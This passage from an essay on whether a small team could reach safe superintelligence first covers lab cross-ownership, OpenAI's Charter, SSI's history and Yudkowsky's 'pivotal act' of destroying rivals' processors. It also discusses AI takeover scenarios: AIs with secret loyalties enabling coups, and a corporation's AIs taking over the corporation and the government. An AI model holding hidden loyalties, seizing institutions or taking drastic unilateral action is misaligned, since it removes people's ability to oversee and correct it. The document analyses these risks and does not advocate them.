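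Owning shares in each other might give rival projects a reason to be careful. Suppose two equally placed projects are racing for a prize worth 100. Cutting corners raises a project's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, but adds a 5% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If the winner keeps the whole prize, a project's expected payoff is 50 if it is careful and 57 if it cuts corners. If each project owns half of the other, they split the prize whoever wins, so the expected payoff is 50 if it is careful and 47.5 if it cuts corners. An agreement to share the gains could therefore make care worthwhile even for self-interested projects, without one project having to dominate.

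Hanson expected distrust to be the main obstacle to rival projects holding shares in each other. A small team faces another obstacle, because 1% of a rival's shares brings 1% of its profits but almost no say over its AI's goals. Shares help settle how winners treat losers, but Yudkowsky worried about whether the AI would obey anyone. Owning shares in every project doesn't protect the team if they all make the same mistake about whether their AI will obey.

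OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A small team with the right insight could therefore have had a large company's staff and computers behind it without outgrowing its rivals. But the Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, and OpenAI would have had to decide for itself whether a project was careful enough and close enough. To convince OpenAI, the team would probably have had to reveal the insight that put it ahead before knowing whether OpenAI would help.

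Yudkowsky gave developers similar advice in 2021, though he was pessimistic about coordination. He said that those who didn't want to destroy the world should consider joining whoever was in the lead, and shouldn't be too picky about it. He thought this might delay the world's destruction by only a year, but that even a year was worth gaining.

In late 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* instead favoured "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed". The statement did not withdraw or mention the Charter's promise. OpenAI proposed common standards that would limit how much smarter than people an AI may be and require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes certain thresholds. It complained that it had paused work on its most capable models in September without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards, although this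 put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

To help create a shared measure of progress, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, changed over time. It has also agreed to let at least some outside evaluators work inside the company. Kokotajlo has since proposed a broader plan, "AI 2040", which he discussed on a podcast from the law and national security publication Lawfare. Under it, the United States and China would be extremely open with each other about AI research, so that neither would have to race out of fear of what the other was hiding.

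Under arrangements like these, a small group can matter as an inspector or as the author of a standard. But it has influence only while the large developers accept its judgement, and a large developer that stays outside the arrangement can undo much of the work. The Center for AI Safety thinks Chinese cooperation could be the biggest challenge for a slowdown. It adds that Chinese companies would probably slow down too if American companies did, because they often copy American models by distillation. If so, their reliance on copying would help keep the arrangement in place.

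### Working through a state or a large company

A small team can also become large by taking control of a large existing organisation, which would replace almost all of the growth it would otherwise need. The United States, for example, produces about a quarter of the world's output. A team that controlled all of that capacity would need fewer than two relative doublings to reach half of the world's total, compared with about 20 for a team that starts with a millionth.

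The peaceful option is for a small team to work inside a leading developer. In 2021 Yudkowsky wanted to try some ideas with about five people he trusted at a company such as Anthropic or DeepMind, in a unit that kept its results from the rest of the company. He expected any secret known to 150 employees to leak, either because someone told outsiders over a beer or because someone copied the code once its value was clear to everyone. He also wanted companies to reward researchers for unpublished discoveries, since researchers who must publish to get promoted have a reason to speed up everyone's progress.

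A team like this can use a large company's computers, but management can take them away. As OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever had far more standing there than most researchers. He also led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, according to the website i-SCOOP. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI turned toward products, which left his team with fewer resources for safety research, according to the JNS article *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. In November 2023 he helped remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but Altman was back within days. The Superalignment team no longer exists.

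In the other version, the small team takes control by force or trickery. Kokotajlo thinks small groups commonly gain control of large ones. He imagines a corporation taking over the American government through lobbying and activism backed by advanced technology, with "maybe some skullduggery". He usually assumes that the corporation's own AIs have already taken over the corporation. A reader of the 2021 discussion pointed to the Spanish conquistadors, who got a hundred times as many local warriors to fight for them, even while the Spanish were fighting one another. Another reader replied that the Spanish were far ahead in technology because the two sides had been isolated until then, and that such gaps are harder to open today.

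Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers. If AIs do those jobs and obey one person, or have a secret loyalty trained into them, a handful of people might succeed without much help. People who study this danger call it an AI-enabled coup.

For a team that wants AI to have good goals, a coup is close to self-defeating. The team has to trust its AI with an army and a government, and it can't easily ask other people to keep the AI in check while using the AI against them. If the team has misjudged the AI's goals, the coup gives the AI control of a state. Even if the team has judged them correctly, it has committed the act of war that Hanson warned about, and no procedure for consulting humanity's wishes is likely to reassure the people it has overthrown.

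Governments may also be able to defend themselves. Rulers who fear a coup often keep several forces that watch one another. The reader who doubted the comparison with the conquistadors suggested doing the same with AIs that have different loyalties. He noted that such precautions are said to make an army less effective, so a government in an arms race might neglect them.

### One act that stops everyone else

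By 2021 Yudkowsky was considering a much narrower AI than one that carries out humanity's extrapolated wishes. It would be superintelligent at designing proteins, and molecular machines that proteins could build, but would not try to improve itself further. It would be worse than a person at psychological manipulation, because its makers would have asked it not to think much about it. The team would use the AI's inventions to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and would leave everything else about the future open. Yudkowsky calls a step like this a "pivotal act". In 2022 he gave a deliberately crude example, in which nanomachines destroy the world's graphics processors.

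This plan doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky had come to think that developers might push an AI past human level just by adding computing power, and that it might then stay well short of superintelligence for a while. The AI needs to provide only one technology that nobody can counter, but the team still has to finish before its competitors do:

time to make the limited AI safe + time to carry out the act < time until a rival builds a dangerous AI

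Yudkowsky thought the rival would need between three months and two years to catch up. In his scenario, DeepMind builds the technology first and somebody else follows a year later. Within a couple more years it reaches Facebook, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that stole the code from other intelligence agencies. He saw no way to make a sufficiently powerful AI safe in that time, so he didn't expect the plan to work without what he called a miracle.

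Even with a breakthrough in safety, the team would need to have kept its work secret for years. If developers kept publishing until a system was obviously going to reach general intelligence, a competitor would already have almost everything it needed and might take only three more months. The plan therefore still relies on a weaker form of the assumption that progress stays local. The team needs a lead over every rival, including the most reckless, in one decisive technology, but it doesn't have to outgrow the world.

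A careful team may need an even longer lead. People can check an AI that draws cats, but they can't look at a DNA sequence and tell whether its protein will help build something harmful. One guest suggested using AI only to speed up steps that people already know how to check, and working up to nanotechnology that way. Yudkowsky answered that long before this worked, somebody would take stolen code, build AI the easy way, and end the world. He put the gap at fifty years of ordinary research.

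Readers of the discussion doubted that the team could get that far without interference. One pointed out that governments already become alarmed when countries such as Iran and North Korea work on even a few nuclear weapons, and would probably react similarly to an AI that was pulling ahead. The AI would also be vulnerable to physical attack as long as it depended on people for electricity and hardware. An isolated laboratory that needed few materials might escape notice, but it is unknown whether nanotechnology can begin that way.

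The act's effects also have to last. If the team destroys its rivals' processors, the rivals can build more unless someone keeps stopping them, and they will have good reason to attack the team. A team that has to enforce its ban for decades is in much the same position as the unrivalled power in Yudkowsky's original plan, even if it leaves every other decision to others.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

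After leaving OpenAI in May 2024, Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which looks like a well-funded version of the team in the basement. Fortune (2024) reported that his co-founders were Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. In its founding statement, SSI calls itself the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It planned to increase its AI's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to do this "in peace", without the distraction of selling other products first.

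Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had about 20 employees in early 2025. He told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from the methods used at OpenAI. JNS, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that job candidates had to put their phones in a signal-blocking cage before entering the office. Yudkowsky had recommended similar secrecy.

A team that goes straight to superintelligence assumes that nobody else will get there first and that it can make its AI safe without learning from public use. Sutskever became less sure about avoiding public use. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said, "I now place more importance on AI being deployed", as quoted on Distill Intelligence's *Latest Safe Superintelligence Inc. News & Updates*. He meant releasing it in steps and ahead of time, because people find it hard to imagine very powerful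 AI until they see it. This resembles Hanson's idea of convincing everyone of the danger, with the AI itself as the evidence. But competitors can also study and copy a released model.

He was still optimistic about what a small group could discover. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research. He said that more data and computing power would still help but would no longer produce such large leaps, and that current models generalise far worse than people do. If he is right, a small team with a good idea has a better chance against a rival with a larger budget.

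SSI nevertheless has a large budget. By August 2026 it had more than 50 employees and had raised $7 billion, according to Globes's *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* gives a total of $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. Either figure is well over $100 million per employee. In July SSI gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). SSI can therefore test whether a few dozen people can compete with thousands, but not whether they could do so without this much money and hardware.

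The money has made SSI less independent. Its investors include Alphabet, which owns the competing laboratory DeepMind, so a rival already has a stake in SSI, as Hanson suggested rivals should. Meta tried to buy the company, failed, and in July 2025 hired Gross instead. Globes reports that some investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product, the sort of pressure SSI had hoped to avoid.

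In August 2026 one of those investors, Gavin Baker, said that SSI would release its first model that month. Rumours followed that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, which lets a model keep learning after its training has finished. Such an insight might put a small team ahead, but nobody has confirmed that SSI has it. In October SSI's stated goal was still a safe superintelligence, and by early December there was no public sign of the model. SSI had also published no research in its first two years, so outsiders can't tell whether it is ahead of or behind the large developers.
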